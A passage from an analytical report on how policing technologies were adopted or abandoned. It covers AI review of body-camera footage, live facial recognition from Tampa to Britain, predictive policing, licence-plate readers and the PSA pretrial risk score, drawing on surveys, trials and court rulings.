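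Cost could still reverse some of the growth. In the 2025 survey, 70 percent of agencies with cameras were concerned that the cost of managing video would make their programmes hard to sustain, and 62.5 percent were concerned about the cost of replacing cameras. Nearly half of agencies with 50 officers or fewer were very concerned about replacement, compared with 19 percent of those with more than 100. The federal grants that Kindy described paid for equipment but not for ongoing storage. Only 4 percent of agencies were concerned that their programmes would be hard to sustain because the cameras had not brought the expected benefits.

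Some costs of body cameras fall on offices outside the police department, so a police pilot is unlikely to record them. Prosecutors in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, faced $2.5 million in unexpected staff costs for preparing video. A working group in Virginia estimated that prosecutors needed one more employee for every 75 cameras.

### AI review of the footage

Police and outsiders together review 5 percent or less of this expensive video, according to estimates cited in *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera* (Watts, del Pozo and colleagues, 2025). In Phoenix alone, officers uploaded more than 483,000 hours in 2020. The lack of review may partly explain why camera trials have had mixed results, since officers have little reason to behave differently if nobody is likely to watch the recording. It also means that cameras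 have spread widely without providing much of the supervision that many supporters wanted.

Several companies now sell AI software that reviews all of a police department's body-camera footage. One product, Truleo, transcribes the audio of each encounter, tags phrases that suggest insults, threats or force, and rates the officer's professionalism. A supervisor has to confirm the lowest rating.

In the 2025 survey, 13.6 percent of the agencies with cameras had explored AI review software and 3 percent, or 20 agencies, had adopted it. Another 43 were considering it. Those figures are from the first half of 2025, more than a year ago, so adoption may have risen since. In one way AI review has an easier path than cameras did, because it adds to a system agencies already have. The footage already exists, and most agencies store it with an outside cloud company.

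Officers may be a bigger obstacle to AI software that scores every conversation than they were to body cameras. Cameras offered them protection from false complaints, and by 2025 agencies rated officer support for the cameras as high. The software offers officers less protection. Police unions in Seattle and in Vallejo, California, pushed to stop AI review. In Aurora, Colorado, a study linked Truleo, one such tool, to more professional behavior by officers, but the department still let its contract expire.

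How a department introduces the software may change how officers see it. Watts and colleagues studied two similar Arizona departments that ran six-month trials of Truleo in 2024. Casa Grande turned on a feature that automatically emails officers when the software rates an encounter as highly professional, and Apache Junction turned it off. In a survey of 84 officers, those in Casa Grande considered the software more appropriate for their work. Because the study compared only two departments, some other difference between them could explain the result. In an earlier survey experiment, officers liked feedback from AI much less than feedback delivered by a supervisor.

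## Live facial recognition: dropped in Tampa, expanded in Britain

Body cameras spread from a few trials to most American police agencies without a serious reversal. Live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of people the police are looking for, spread less steadily. Police in Tampa, Florida, tried it in 2001 and dropped it two years later without it having led to an arrest. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) began trials in 2016, and by March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it.

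### From camera to officer

A camera, often on a van, films people in a public place. Software picks out each face, converts its features into a numerical template, and compares it with those of everyone on a watchlist. Police compile the watchlist mainly from custody photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score between 0 and 1. If a score reaches a threshold, officers nearby receive an alert, look at the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person. If there is no match, the system deletes the passer-by's image.

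A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. Because so few passers-by are on any watchlist, even a tiny error rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones. According to POST, the office that briefs the British Parliament on science, the Met's system produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 at a threshold of 0.6. Of these, 2,067 were correct and 962 led to arrests. The ten false alerts amounted to 0.0003 percent of the faces scanned, which implies roughly 3.3 million faces. A system that wrongly flagged one face in a thousand would have produced about 3,300 false alerts. Even if it had found the same 2,067 people, fewer than two in five of its alerts would have been correct.

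Police can also use facial recognition after a crime, which they call retrospective facial recognition. They compare a suspect's picture from a security camera, phone or social media account with a database, such as the 16.5 million facial records in Britain's Police National Database. The software lists the most similar faces, and a person checks them before passing any match to investigators. This method doesn't scan crowds, but the list can include an innocent person who looks like the suspect. British police ran 252,798 of these searches on the national database in 2024.

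### The Tampa pilot

*The Tampa "Smart CCTV" Experiment* (Gates, 2010) traces live facial recognition to the London borough of Newham, which tried it before Tampa. In 1998, Newham added software called FaceIt to its network of 140 fixed and 11 mobile cameras. The borough's security chief wanted to reduce the fear of crime, and Gates concludes that whether the system worked mattered less to the project than whether people believed it did.

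In Tampa, Visionics supplied its FaceIt software free. Police tested it unannounced on the Super Bowl crowd in January 2001. In June they began scanning faces in Ybor City, a nightlife district where they already had 36 cameras. When asked what would happen if the experiment led to no arrests, Detective Bill Todd said, "We'll probably not continue to use it," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Smile, you're on police camera*.

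Stanley and Steinhardt (2002) used Florida's open-records law to obtain the police logs for *Drawing a Blank*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union. Operators had recorded 14 possible matches on four days in July 2001, and all were wrong. Two matched a passer-by with someone of the opposite sex. The department took the system out of service on 11 August, six weeks after it began, though Todd blamed a reorganisation that required new officers to learn the software.

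The system also checked very few people. An operator had to zoom in on each face by hand, and captured 457 on one night that month. Estimates of the district's weekend crowds ranged from 30,000 to 125,000, so the cameras checked roughly 0.4 to 1.5 percent of visitors.

Visionics upgraded the software in 2002 to take video from six cameras at once, but it still identified nobody. In August 2003 the police chief, Bennie Holder, declined to renew the agreement. He said the software had "proved reliable in testing" but had led to no identifications or arrests, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Tampa Police Nix Facial Recognition*. A department spokesman said the reason was the lack of arrests, not privacy, according to Police1, a news site for police officers.

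Gates thinks the failure was political as well as technical. Protesters had walked through Ybor City in gas masks with bar codes stuck to their foreheads, and Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House of Representatives, had called the project Orwellian. To justify such a system, police needed an example of it catching a rapist or murderer, and they never got one. But the opposition had weakened well before the pilot ended. Two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 86 percent of Americans in a Harris poll supported using facial recognition to spot terrorists. This weaker opposition makes the police department's own explanation more believable.

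By September 2003, Virginia Beach was the only American city still using facial recognition cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times' *One Last City Is Scanning for Faces in the Crowd*. Senior officers said the system would stay, though it had led to no arrests in a year. Police had pursued a match only twice. One person disappeared into the crowd, and the other was not the wanted felon. In tests at Boston's airport, two other systems had missed volunteers posing as terrorists 96 times out of 249. A prediction that Tampa's system would spread to other American cities within ten years would have been wrong.

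### Trials in London and South Wales

The Met ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019 and let two University of Essex academics watch the last six. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) traces each alert to its outcome. Of the 42 matches they could analyse, officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the people in the other 26. Four of those people disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the system had correctly identified 8 and misidentified 14.

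The system was verifiably correct in 8 of 42 matches, or 19 percent. Even if it was also right about all four people who got away, the figure would be only 29 percent. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported that the Met attacked the findings, although it had declined an earlier chance to respond to a draft.

Fussey and Murray also criticised the design of the trials. The Met had focused on how well the software performed and had no clear plan for testing whether it helped the police. It also mixed research with real policing, so officers might treat people who avoided the cameras as suspicious, even though people have a right to refuse to take part in a study. Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful.

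A year later, a court ruled against the police over a different pilot of live facial recognition, which South Wales Police had begun in 2017. Ed Bridges, who believed the cameras had scanned him at a peaceful protest and while he was Christmas shopping, took the force to court. The Court of Appeal ruled on 11 August 2020 (*Press Summary*, 2020) that the force's use of the technology was unlawful because it was not "in accordance with the law", as the right to privacy requires. Officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force had also failed to assess the data protection risks properly and to meet its duty to consider equality, according to Tomlinson (2020), a barrister, who called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology. Bridges won on three of his five grounds, which Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) described as a narrow victory.

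The judges objected to the rules around live facial recognition but did not ban it, and police could rewrite the rules. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, issued national guidance, including advice on choosing the threshold. The Met had moved from trials to regular use early in 2020, before the appeal was decided.

### The expansion since 2020

Use grew slowly until 2024. Wilding and Boffey counted 63 van deployments in 2023 and at least 256 in 2024, when the cameras scanned nearly 4.7 million faces (*Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars*). But when they published in May 2025, only eight forces were known to have used the technology.

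The Home Office then paid for ten vans for seven forces, and in January 2026 it announced 40 more, enough in total for every force in England and Wales to have one. In June, *England*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, listed 14 forces that had used live facial recognition. Some had borrowed equipment. Cambridgeshire police borrowed vans from Bedfordshire, and defended their first use of the technology after scanning 56,000 faces (Elworthy, 2026). Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath on 25 November, with vans and advice from South Wales.

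Statewatch's list omits Northamptonshire and dates Hampshire's first use to 2026, although both forces were among Wilding and Boffey's eight. The two lists together name 15 forces, and adding Avon and Somerset would make 16, or 37 percent.

Wide adoption also hides large differences in results between forces. Essex police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or about one for every 19,000 faces. The Met's figures for 2024–25 work out to about one arrest for every 3,500 faces. The two forces may have chosen different places and watchlists, so the gap does not show that Essex's software was worse.

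The Met has also moved from vans to fixed cameras. In a pilot between October 2025 and March 2026, it attached cameras to lampposts in Croydon, south London, and monitored them remotely. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026) reports that the cameras led to 173 arrests and that recorded crime in the area fell 10.5 percent from the previous year. A fall in one area over one year could have many causes. By June the Met had not released its full evaluation, but that month it announced that it would put dozens of fixed cameras in the West End by the end of 2026. It had scaled back an earlier plan for the West End before the Croydon pilot began.

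Officers in some forces can now also use a phone app to photograph a person who refuses to give a name, or seems to have given a false one, and search police databases for the face. *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) reports that South Wales and Gwent police already have such an app, and that Merseyside put one on 125 officers' phones in a pilot last November. West Midlands police run similar searches on images from body cameras. The Home Office denies planning a national rollout and leaves the choice to each force. But Thames Valley and West Yorkshire have explored adding the feature to a Motorola policing app that, the company says, more than half of British forces use. That would make adoption much easier, just as American cities found it easier to change a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one.

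### Error, privacy and the police reply

Critics object first that the software makes mistakes, and more of them with some groups than others. In 2025 tests of an algorithm that British police use for stored photographs, Black and Asian faces produced more false matches than white ones. The software was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. Facial recognition can also perform worse on the street than in testing.

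The police reply that the live systems are different and that they set them carefully. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for Britain's police chiefs, told Wilding and Boffey, "I don't want to use a biased algorithm in London." The Met uses a threshold at which tests found no statistically significant difference in errors by sex or ethnicity, and an officer looks at every alert. The Home Office has tested a replacement for the stored-photograph algorithm, which forces can adopt from next year. The Met reported only one false alert in the Croydon pilot, during which more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras. That result counters the complaint that most alerts are wrong, as they were in 2019, but it does not measure how many wanted people the cameras missed.

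Better accuracy does not answer the privacy objection, because the cameras scan the face of everyone who passes, though almost none of them are wanted. In May 2026 the Met used the cameras as part of policing a protest for the first time, and critics fear this will discourage people from attending protests. Akiko Hart, the director of the campaign group Liberty, said the Met should pause its use of the technology until there is a law governing it (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). Statewatch accepts that arguments about bias will probably become less convincing as the software improves, and bases its case on the effects of surveillance itself.

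Police answer that they immediately delete images of people who do not match, that they tell the public where the cameras are, and that most people support the technology. In Home Office research in 2025, 64 percent of respondents supported police use of facial recognition and 11 percent opposed it. British police can also point to the kind of success that Tampa lacked. In 2025, a court jailed a registered sex offender after a live camera led officers to him while he was alone with a six-year-old girl. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, defended the expansion by saying policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Public support and arrests do not settle how much surveillance is proportionate, which the courts and Parliament have to decide.

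The government has promised a law, and on 4 November 2026 it proposed a statutory code of practice, mandatory bias testing, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies. William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and cameras, welcomed the plan but asked how the law would define necessity and whether the watchdog would have enough money. As of 17 November, he was still waiting for the bill to reach Parliament, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026).

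### Counting the lag

How long live facial recognition took to spread depends on the starting point. The table gives the years from each starting point to March 2026, when 30 percent of forces in England and Wales used it, and shows whether it reached half of eligible bodies, here 22 forces, within ten years.

| Starting point | Years to 30% of forces | Ten-year deadline | Half of forces by then? |
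|---|---|---|---|
| Newham, 1998 | 28 | 2008 | No |
| Tampa, 2001 | 25 | 2011 | No |
| London trials, 2016 | 10 | 2026 | Almost certainly not |
| South Wales pilot, 2017 | 9 | 2027 | Possible |
| Regular use in London, 2020 | 6 | 2030 | Likely |

The growth formula used for body cameras gives a rough date for the halfway point. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the log-odds of adoption were:

May 2025: ln(8 / 35) ≈ −1.48

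March 2026: ln(13 / 30) ≈ −0.84

The log-odds of a force using live facial recognition rose by 0.64 in ten months, or about 0.77 a year. At that rate they would reach zero, meaning half of forces use it, about 1.1 years after March 2026, in the spring of 2027. That is almost exactly ten years after the South Wales pilot began, so the heuristic might narrowly pass if the count starts with that pilot and narrowly fail if it starts with London's. But the delivery date of the vans will probably matter more than past growth.

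The start date should not be 2020, because regular use is not a pilot. The harder choice is between 1998 and 2016. It is reasonable to treat the 2016 software as a new tool, because FaceIt could hardly recognise anyone on a street, but then Newham and Tampa must stay on the list as failed pilots of an older tool. A forecaster who picks a new start date whenever a technology improves, and leaves out the earlier attempts, will find that pilots nearly always succeed quickly.

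### What changed after Tampa

Accuracy improved a great deal. All 14 of Tampa's recorded matches were wrong. In London, outside researchers found that 19 percent of matches in 2018 and 2019 were verifiably right, while the Met counted more than 99 percent of its own alerts as right in 2024–25. The comparison is imperfect because different people did the counting, but the difference is far too large to come from that alone.

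Accuracy cannot explain the timing of the recent growth, though. Britain's National Physical Laboratory had found a substantial improvement by 2023, yet two years later only eight forces had used live facial recognition. The number rose quickly once the Home Office started paying for vans. The law seems to have affected the pace least. The 2020 ruling made police write clearer rules, but more than a third of forces will probably have used the technology before Parliament passes a law about it.

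An abandoned pilot can be a poor guide to the long run if the reason for dropping it can change. Tampa's police gave up live facial recognition because the software found nobody, a problem that better software could fix. A forecaster in 2003 would have been right to expect no spread for many years, but that did not mean the technology would never spread. Recording why a pilot ended is therefore useful, though one revival doesn't show how often others will follow.

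### The United States since Tampa

American police had access to better software too, but they have not followed Britain in expanding live facial recognition. Most of the American evidence concerns searches of stored photographs, which should be easier to adopt than live cameras because they need no vans or officers on the street.

Detroit's use of facial recognition fell sharply without a ban. Its police began using the technology in 2017 and ran 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. The software had contributed to the wrongful arrests of three Black residents, including Porcha Woodruff, whom police held for 11 hours in 2023 when she was eight months pregnant. A 2024 legal settlement tightened the rules, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026). The city spent $2.4 million on the technology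 between 2017 and 2022 and nothing since, partly because it can use the state police's system. A survey of adopters would still count Detroit, although only one of its nine searches in 2025 produced a lead.

Police departments in Virginia made almost no use of facial recognition after the state allowed it. In 2021, the state barred local police from using the technology without its approval. A law passed a year later let them use it from 2023 under set rules, but no department publicly reported doing so in 2023 or 2024. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services surveyed 199 departments to find out why for its report *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). Of the 154 that gave usable answers, 3 had used it. Two of them had not reported their use because they wanted to protect investigations, and the third did not know it had to report.

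Lack of money was the most common reason Virginia departments gave for not using the technology, but 57 said they had never thought of it. Only 8 of the 132 that had not considered it blamed the state's policy or reporting rules. Of those 132, 106 said they would not consider it in the next two years and 26 said they might. The state police had the software but reported no searches and gave it up in March 2024. Britain's Home Office can buy vans for all 43 forces, whereas each small department in Virginia has to decide it wants the technology and find the money itself.

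Several cities have restricted the technology, with mixed effects. San Francisco banned police use in 2019, but officers there and in Austin, Texas, got around the limits by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches for them, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move*. New Orleans banned it in 2020 but in 2022 began allowing searches for specified violent crimes if trained examiners at a state facility checked the results.

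Live facial recognition arrived in New Orleans without a public pilot. From 2023, a nonprofit called Project NOLA ran it on 200 cameras that residents and businesses had installed on private property. When a camera spotted someone on a wanted list, the group's app sent the location to police officers' phones. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, and supporters credit them with helping to reduce crime. But the city's chief public defender, Danny Engelberg, argued that using a private group removed the safeguards that apply to police. In 2025, shortly before *The Washington Post* published an investigation, the department said it would suspend the alerts. For two years New Orleans had a working version of what Tampa had tried, but a forecaster relying on lists of official police pilots would have missed it.

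## Predictive policing and licence-plate readers: one 2011 forecast, two outcomes

In March 2011, the Police Executive Research Forum surveyed American police agencies about the technology they used and expected to use. Of those that replied, 70 percent already used some form of predictive policing, and 90 percent planned to use more of it within five years. For licence-plate readers, cameras that read the plates of passing cars, the figures were 71 and 85 percent. The survey results suggested that both tools would spread, predictive policing slightly more. But the best-known predictive policing company closed in 2023, while plate readers now operate in thousands of American communities.

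### What the survey counted

The forum defined predictive policing as "the advanced use of information/technology to predict and prevent crime", which is broad enough to include mapping past burglaries. Many agencies evidently read it broadly. When asked what they did, 24 named crime-mapping software, 16 said they were trying to stop serial offenders, and 15 said they sorted old records to decide where to send officers.

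The number of users is also inconsistent. The forum wrote that 69 agencies used predictive policing, but it had received just over 70 replies, and 70 percent of those is about 50. Perhaps 69 was the number that answered the question.

The agencies that replied had 949 officers on average, far more than a typical American department, which matters a great deal for plate readers. Two years later, 17 percent of departments used plate readers in a federal survey that covered departments of all sizes, the Office of Justice Programs' *Local Police Departments, 2013*, according to Security Magazine. Agencies keen on technology were probably also more likely to reply to the forum. The forum thanked by name two sales executives from its sponsor, Motorola Solutions.

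### How the crime forecasts worked

The best-known predictive policing software was PredPol, whose maker renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Bill Bratton, a former Los Angeles police chief, wanted to know whether past data could predict where crimes would happen, and police departments and universities developed a model from that idea. Santa Cruz police began their pilot in 2011, and the company based itself in the city the following year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing*.

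PredPol used a department's crime reports to produce a daily list of the places and times where particular crimes were most likely. In Los Angeles the places appeared as red squares on a map each morning. Officers were supposed to patrol the squares, and the company said officers' presence alone would deter crime. Unlike the tools some courts use to assess the risk of individual defendants, PredPol scored places.

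Predictive policing is hard to evaluate because, if officers patrol a square and no crime occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented a crime. Evaluators therefore need to know which squares the police visited, and few departments could provide that information. In March 2019, the inspector general who oversees the Los Angeles police could not determine whether the city's programme had reduced crime.

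Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, was nearly a clean test of the software's predictions because its officers largely ignored them. Of the 23,760 locations the software flagged between February and December 2018, officers passed through only 129, and officials said those visits were coincidences. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* excludes those 129 and compares the other 23,631 predictions with crimes reported during the same shift. Fewer than 100, or less than half a percent, matched. The rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1 percent for burglaries. An officer following the predictions would have visited more than 230 locations for each one where the predicted type of crime occurred, and would still have had to be there at the right time during a shift of more than 11 hours.

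The test has two weaknesses, but neither makes the software look useful. Victims report less than half of all crimes to the police, so the true success rate may have been about twice as high, which is still under 1 percent. The software also issued about 80 predictions a day in a city that never reported more than 22 crimes in one day, so even a perfect forecaster could hardly have been right more than about a quarter of the time. That explains some of the failures, but 80 predictions a day are of little use to a department paying to learn where to send a few patrol cars.

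### Cancellations before the bans

Departments mostly gave up on the software because it didn't help them. The American association of criminal defence lawyers, a critic of such tools, lists nine departments that dropped data-driven policing programmes or lost permission to use them, in NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*. Five of them had complained about results or value for money:

- Milpitas, California, left one year into a three-year contract worth $37,000.
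- Mountain View, California, spent more than $60,000 between 2013 and 2018 and called the results "mixed".
- Palo Alto, California, gave up after three years because it "didn't get any value of it".
- Rio Rancho, New Mexico, said the software wasn't telling it anything it didn't know.
- Hagerstown, Maryland, cancelled in 2018 after a study found that crimes reported at a police station had skewed the predictions.

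A list of cancellations can't show how common they were, but Plainfield and Elgin, Illinois, which are not on the list, had similar experiences. Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year and also dropped the software. According to a thesis by Elgin's police chief, officers there thought they could make much the same predictions from experience. When the department complained, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime. That warning applies to many of the small departments that would have to adopt a tool for it to spread through American policing.

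Political opposition produced the other four entries on the list. Santa Cruz's police chief, Andy Mills, stopped using PredPol in 2017, and the city council made that decision permanent by banning predictive policing in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Pittsburgh suspended its programme that month over concerns about racial bias, and New Orleans and Oakland passed bans within the next seven months.

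Critics argued that software trained on past police data would keep sending officers to the Black and Latino neighbourhoods they already patrolled. An earlier investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo had found that PredPol's forecasts fell disproportionately on Black, Latino and poor neighbourhoods in 38 cities. Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, replied that officers without guidance rely on their own judgment, which can also be biased. He is right that the software should be compared with the officers it would guide, but nobody seems to have made that comparison. The source of the disparity is also uncertain. In a 2012 federal report, Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely than others to report crimes, so forecasts based on reports would lean towards their neighbourhoods even if officers were unbiased.

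Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. The Markup asked the 37 other cities in its investigation whether a prediction had ever led directly to an arrest, and none could name one.

### What Michigan officials knew in 2024

In spring 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan asked the state's local governments whether their police used predictive tools, such as AI that helps to anticipate or assess crime. CLOSUP's *Likelihood of using predictive policing tools* reports that 2 percent said their police already used such tools, 17 percent thought adoption likely, 30 percent thought it unlikely, and 51 percent did not know. In places with more than 30,000 people, 7 percent said their police used them and 46 percent did not know.

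The 70 percent in 2011 and the 2 percent in 2024 are not directly comparable, because the two surveys asked different people about different things. The forum asked mostly large police agencies and used a very broad definition. The Michigan survey went to local officials, many of them in small townships and villages that may not run their own police. Even if every official who did not know worked in a place that used the tools, the total would be 53 percent, well below the forum's figure. The 17 percent who expected adoption is high compared with the 2 percent who had the tools, and expectations also exceeded use in 2011.

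### How plate readers spread

A plate reader photographs each passing car, and software reads the plate and checks it against a "hot list", such as the FBI's records of stolen vehicles. If the plate is on the list, the system alerts an officer, who must confirm the information before making an arrest. The system also stores the plate, time and place, so police can later look up where a car has been.

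The US Border Patrol first used licence-plate readers in the late 1990s, and police departments adopted them in the 2000s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024). By 2020 every police department serving more than a million people had them, as did nearly 90 percent of sheriffs' offices with at least 500 deputies. In separate federal figures cited in the Brennan Center's *Automatic License Plate Readers*, the share was 75 percent of departments in cities of 100,000 or more. Well over half of large departments therefore had them. Small departments were far behind in 2013, and their adoption since is harder to measure.

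Early trials of licence-plate readers produced results that police could count. In one trial, funded by a federal research agency, the Police Executive Research Forum and police in Mesa, Arizona, tested four readers over 48 weeks. They randomly chose where and when a four-officer car-theft unit used the readers, and where it checked plates by hand.

| | With readers | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Plates checked | About 751,000 | About 89,000 |
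| Matches | 44 | 10 |
| Arrests | 15 | 7 |
| Vehicles recovered | 14 | 7 |

Officers working by hand chose better which plates to check, finding one match per 8,900 plates against one per 17,000 for the readers. But the readers checked so many more plates that they produced four times as many matches. Car thefts in the target areas did not fall. Christopher Koper, the forum's research director, thought police would need many more readers to deter thieves. The numbers are small, and the forum was testing a technology that most of the agencies it surveyed already owned. Still, a police chief could see from that table what the money had bought. In Takoma Park, Maryland, police kept the readers after a one-year pilot, despite some residents' objections, because arrests and vehicle recoveries had gone up.

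The forum's agencies expected to have readers on a quarter of their vehicles within five years. Much of the later growth instead came from fixed cameras on poles. *Flock Safety has been a venture darling* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Flock Safety, the company behind most of the recent publicity, started in Atlanta in 2017 by selling cameras to homeowners' associations and by August 2026 operated in more than 5,000 communities in 49 states. That figure includes private customers, so it can't be converted into a share of police departments. Prices had also fallen. A new reader cost $15,000 to $20,000, but by 2020 software that added plate reading to an existing camera could cost as little as $50.

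### The backlash of 2026

Koper noted that the Mesa trial had drawn little public reaction, probably because it was small and few people knew about it. Pilots generally have this weakness, because a trial with four cars cannot show how a city will react to a permanent network. In August 2026, neighbouring Tempe shut off all 33 of its Flock readers and said it would not hire another company to replace them, according to Centers (2026), in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*.

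Many of the complaints concern misuse by police. By August, The Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of officers searching the databases without authorisation, often men looking up their wives, girlfriends or former partners. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that an officer in San Jose, California, looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she had been. Critics also allege that departments have broken state law by sharing data with federal immigration officers.

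Secure Justice, a California group that opposes surveillance, has counted 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). If Flock serves at least 5,000 communities, 214 is about 4 percent of them. Another year at August's pace would add about 1,080, or roughly a fifth of the 5,000. But August was exceptional and may not be a good guide to the next year.

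The count is also a poor measure of abandonment. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions, some of which may end, as well as terminations and decisions not to renew. It covers only Flock, and privacy experts told Gioino that some cities had left Flock and signed with a competitor. Tempe's decision counts as abandonment, but nobody seems to have published a figure that separates abandonment from a change of supplier.

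States have mostly restricted the readers without banning them. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Texas and Florida significantly limited the use of Flock within two weeks of each other. Missouri's governor, who calls the readers an "incredibly effective crime-fighting tool", ordered monthly audits and a 30-day limit on keeping most records. Wyoming legislators considered a three-minute limit.

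Flock announced on 2 December that it would cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs after growing more slowly than it had expected, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). The company is still growing, and it now claims more than 6,000 communities and 20 billion plate readings a month, as TechSpot's *Flock is cutting more than a quarter of its workforce* (2026) reports. Plate readers may be near their limit in places that object to them, but they are far from collapsing as predictive policing did.

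### What set the two tools apart

Plate readers probably spread further than predictive policing mainly because an officer can check an alert about a stolen car within minutes. A forecast that a burglary is likely somewhere during an 11-hour shift gives the officer nothing specific to check, and a patrol that prevents the burglary has no visible result. Evidence of reduced crime does not explain the difference. Some studies found that predictive policing cut crime and others found almost no effect, while the Mesa trial found that plate readers did not reduce car theft.

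Plate readers also gave police new information, because no officer can memorise a list of stolen cars or remember where a particular car was days earlier. Predictive policing added less, since experienced officers already had a good idea of where crimes tended to happen, as those in Elgin and Rio Rancho pointed out.

Predictive policing worked only if officers changed where they patrolled, and Plainfield's officers did not. Fixed licence-plate readers work without any change in patrols, and detectives can search their records months later. The readers also became more useful as other departments bought them, since police could search a wider network. That shared network helped Flock to grow, but it also let an officer in one city track a former partner through another city's system, and the sharing is now leading to cancellations.

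Both tools met public opposition, but it did more damage to predictive policing, whose users had few results to defend it with. Missouri's governor can praise plate readers while restricting them because police can point to recovered cars and solved cases.

### Predictive methods under other names

Crime maps and sorted records made up much of what the forum counted as predictive policing in 2011, and they outlasted PredPol, so predictive policing by the forum's definition is probably still common. Forecasts of where officers should go on each shift have become rarer, but some of the people and products behind them have moved to SoundThinking, a police technology company formerly called ShotSpotter. SoundThinking bought PredPol's competitor HunchLab in 2018. In 2023 it hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, Resource Router. It said it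 had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code.

Geolitica had already begun to sell services without predictions. In 2022 it offered police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automated daily patrol guidance. San Ramon bought the cheapest level, and the lower levels offered tools for managing patrols, such as maps of where officers had been.

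Researchers at Rutgers University developed another method, risk terrain modelling, which combines crime and land-use data to find features of a place that may encourage crime. In Newark, New Jersey, the method linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. Geolitica and SoundThinking advertised that their patrol software could include elements of the method.

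Former Geolitica customers that use Resource Router only to record patrols have abandoned predictive policing. Those that use it to decide where to patrol based on past crimes have only changed supplier, even if their councils would say in a survey that they have no predictive policing.

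## Pretrial risk scores in US courts

The crime-forecasting software that many police departments dropped scored places, but many American courts use tools that score people. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home or must wait for trial in jail. Judges often set cash bail, a sum the defendant has to pay to get out. A pretrial risk score is a number computed from the defendant's record to estimate the chance that someone on release will miss a court date or face a new arrest. (Some welfare and child-protection agencies use risk scores for their own decisions.)

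The best-documented pretrial score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Kentucky adopted in 2013. By July 2026, *Implementing the PSA*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), listed four states that used it statewide and 148 other counties and cities. The APPR project helps courts adopt the PSA, with money from the philanthropy that created the PSA.

### What the judge sees

The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant, listed in APPR's *How the PSA Works*: age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, earlier convictions for misdemeanours, for felonies and for violent crimes, missed court dates in the past two years, missed court dates before that, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Each fact carries a fixed number of points. The totals produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a flag if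 a new arrest for violence is more likely.

The PSA does not recommend release or detention. Each court system draws up its own table that matches scores to release conditions, and the judge may disregard both the score and the table, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*.

The scores sort people by risk, but far from precisely. APPR's *PSA Research* reports that among people released in New Jersey, prosecutors charged 9 percent of those with the lowest new-arrest score with another offence before trial, compared with 53 percent of those with the highest. Researchers usually measure such tools by the chance that, for example, a random person who missed court had a higher score than a random person who did not, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In the studies that APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) reviews, the PSA got between 0.55 and 0.68,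 so at best it ranks such a pair correctly about two times in three.

### From the first pilots to 152 places

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, the philanthropy of a billionaire investor and his wife, built the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from about 750,000 past cases. After introducing it in Kentucky, the foundation announced pilots in four Arizona counties and one Arizona city, in Santa Cruz County, California, and in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. Several Colorado judges also planned to use it.

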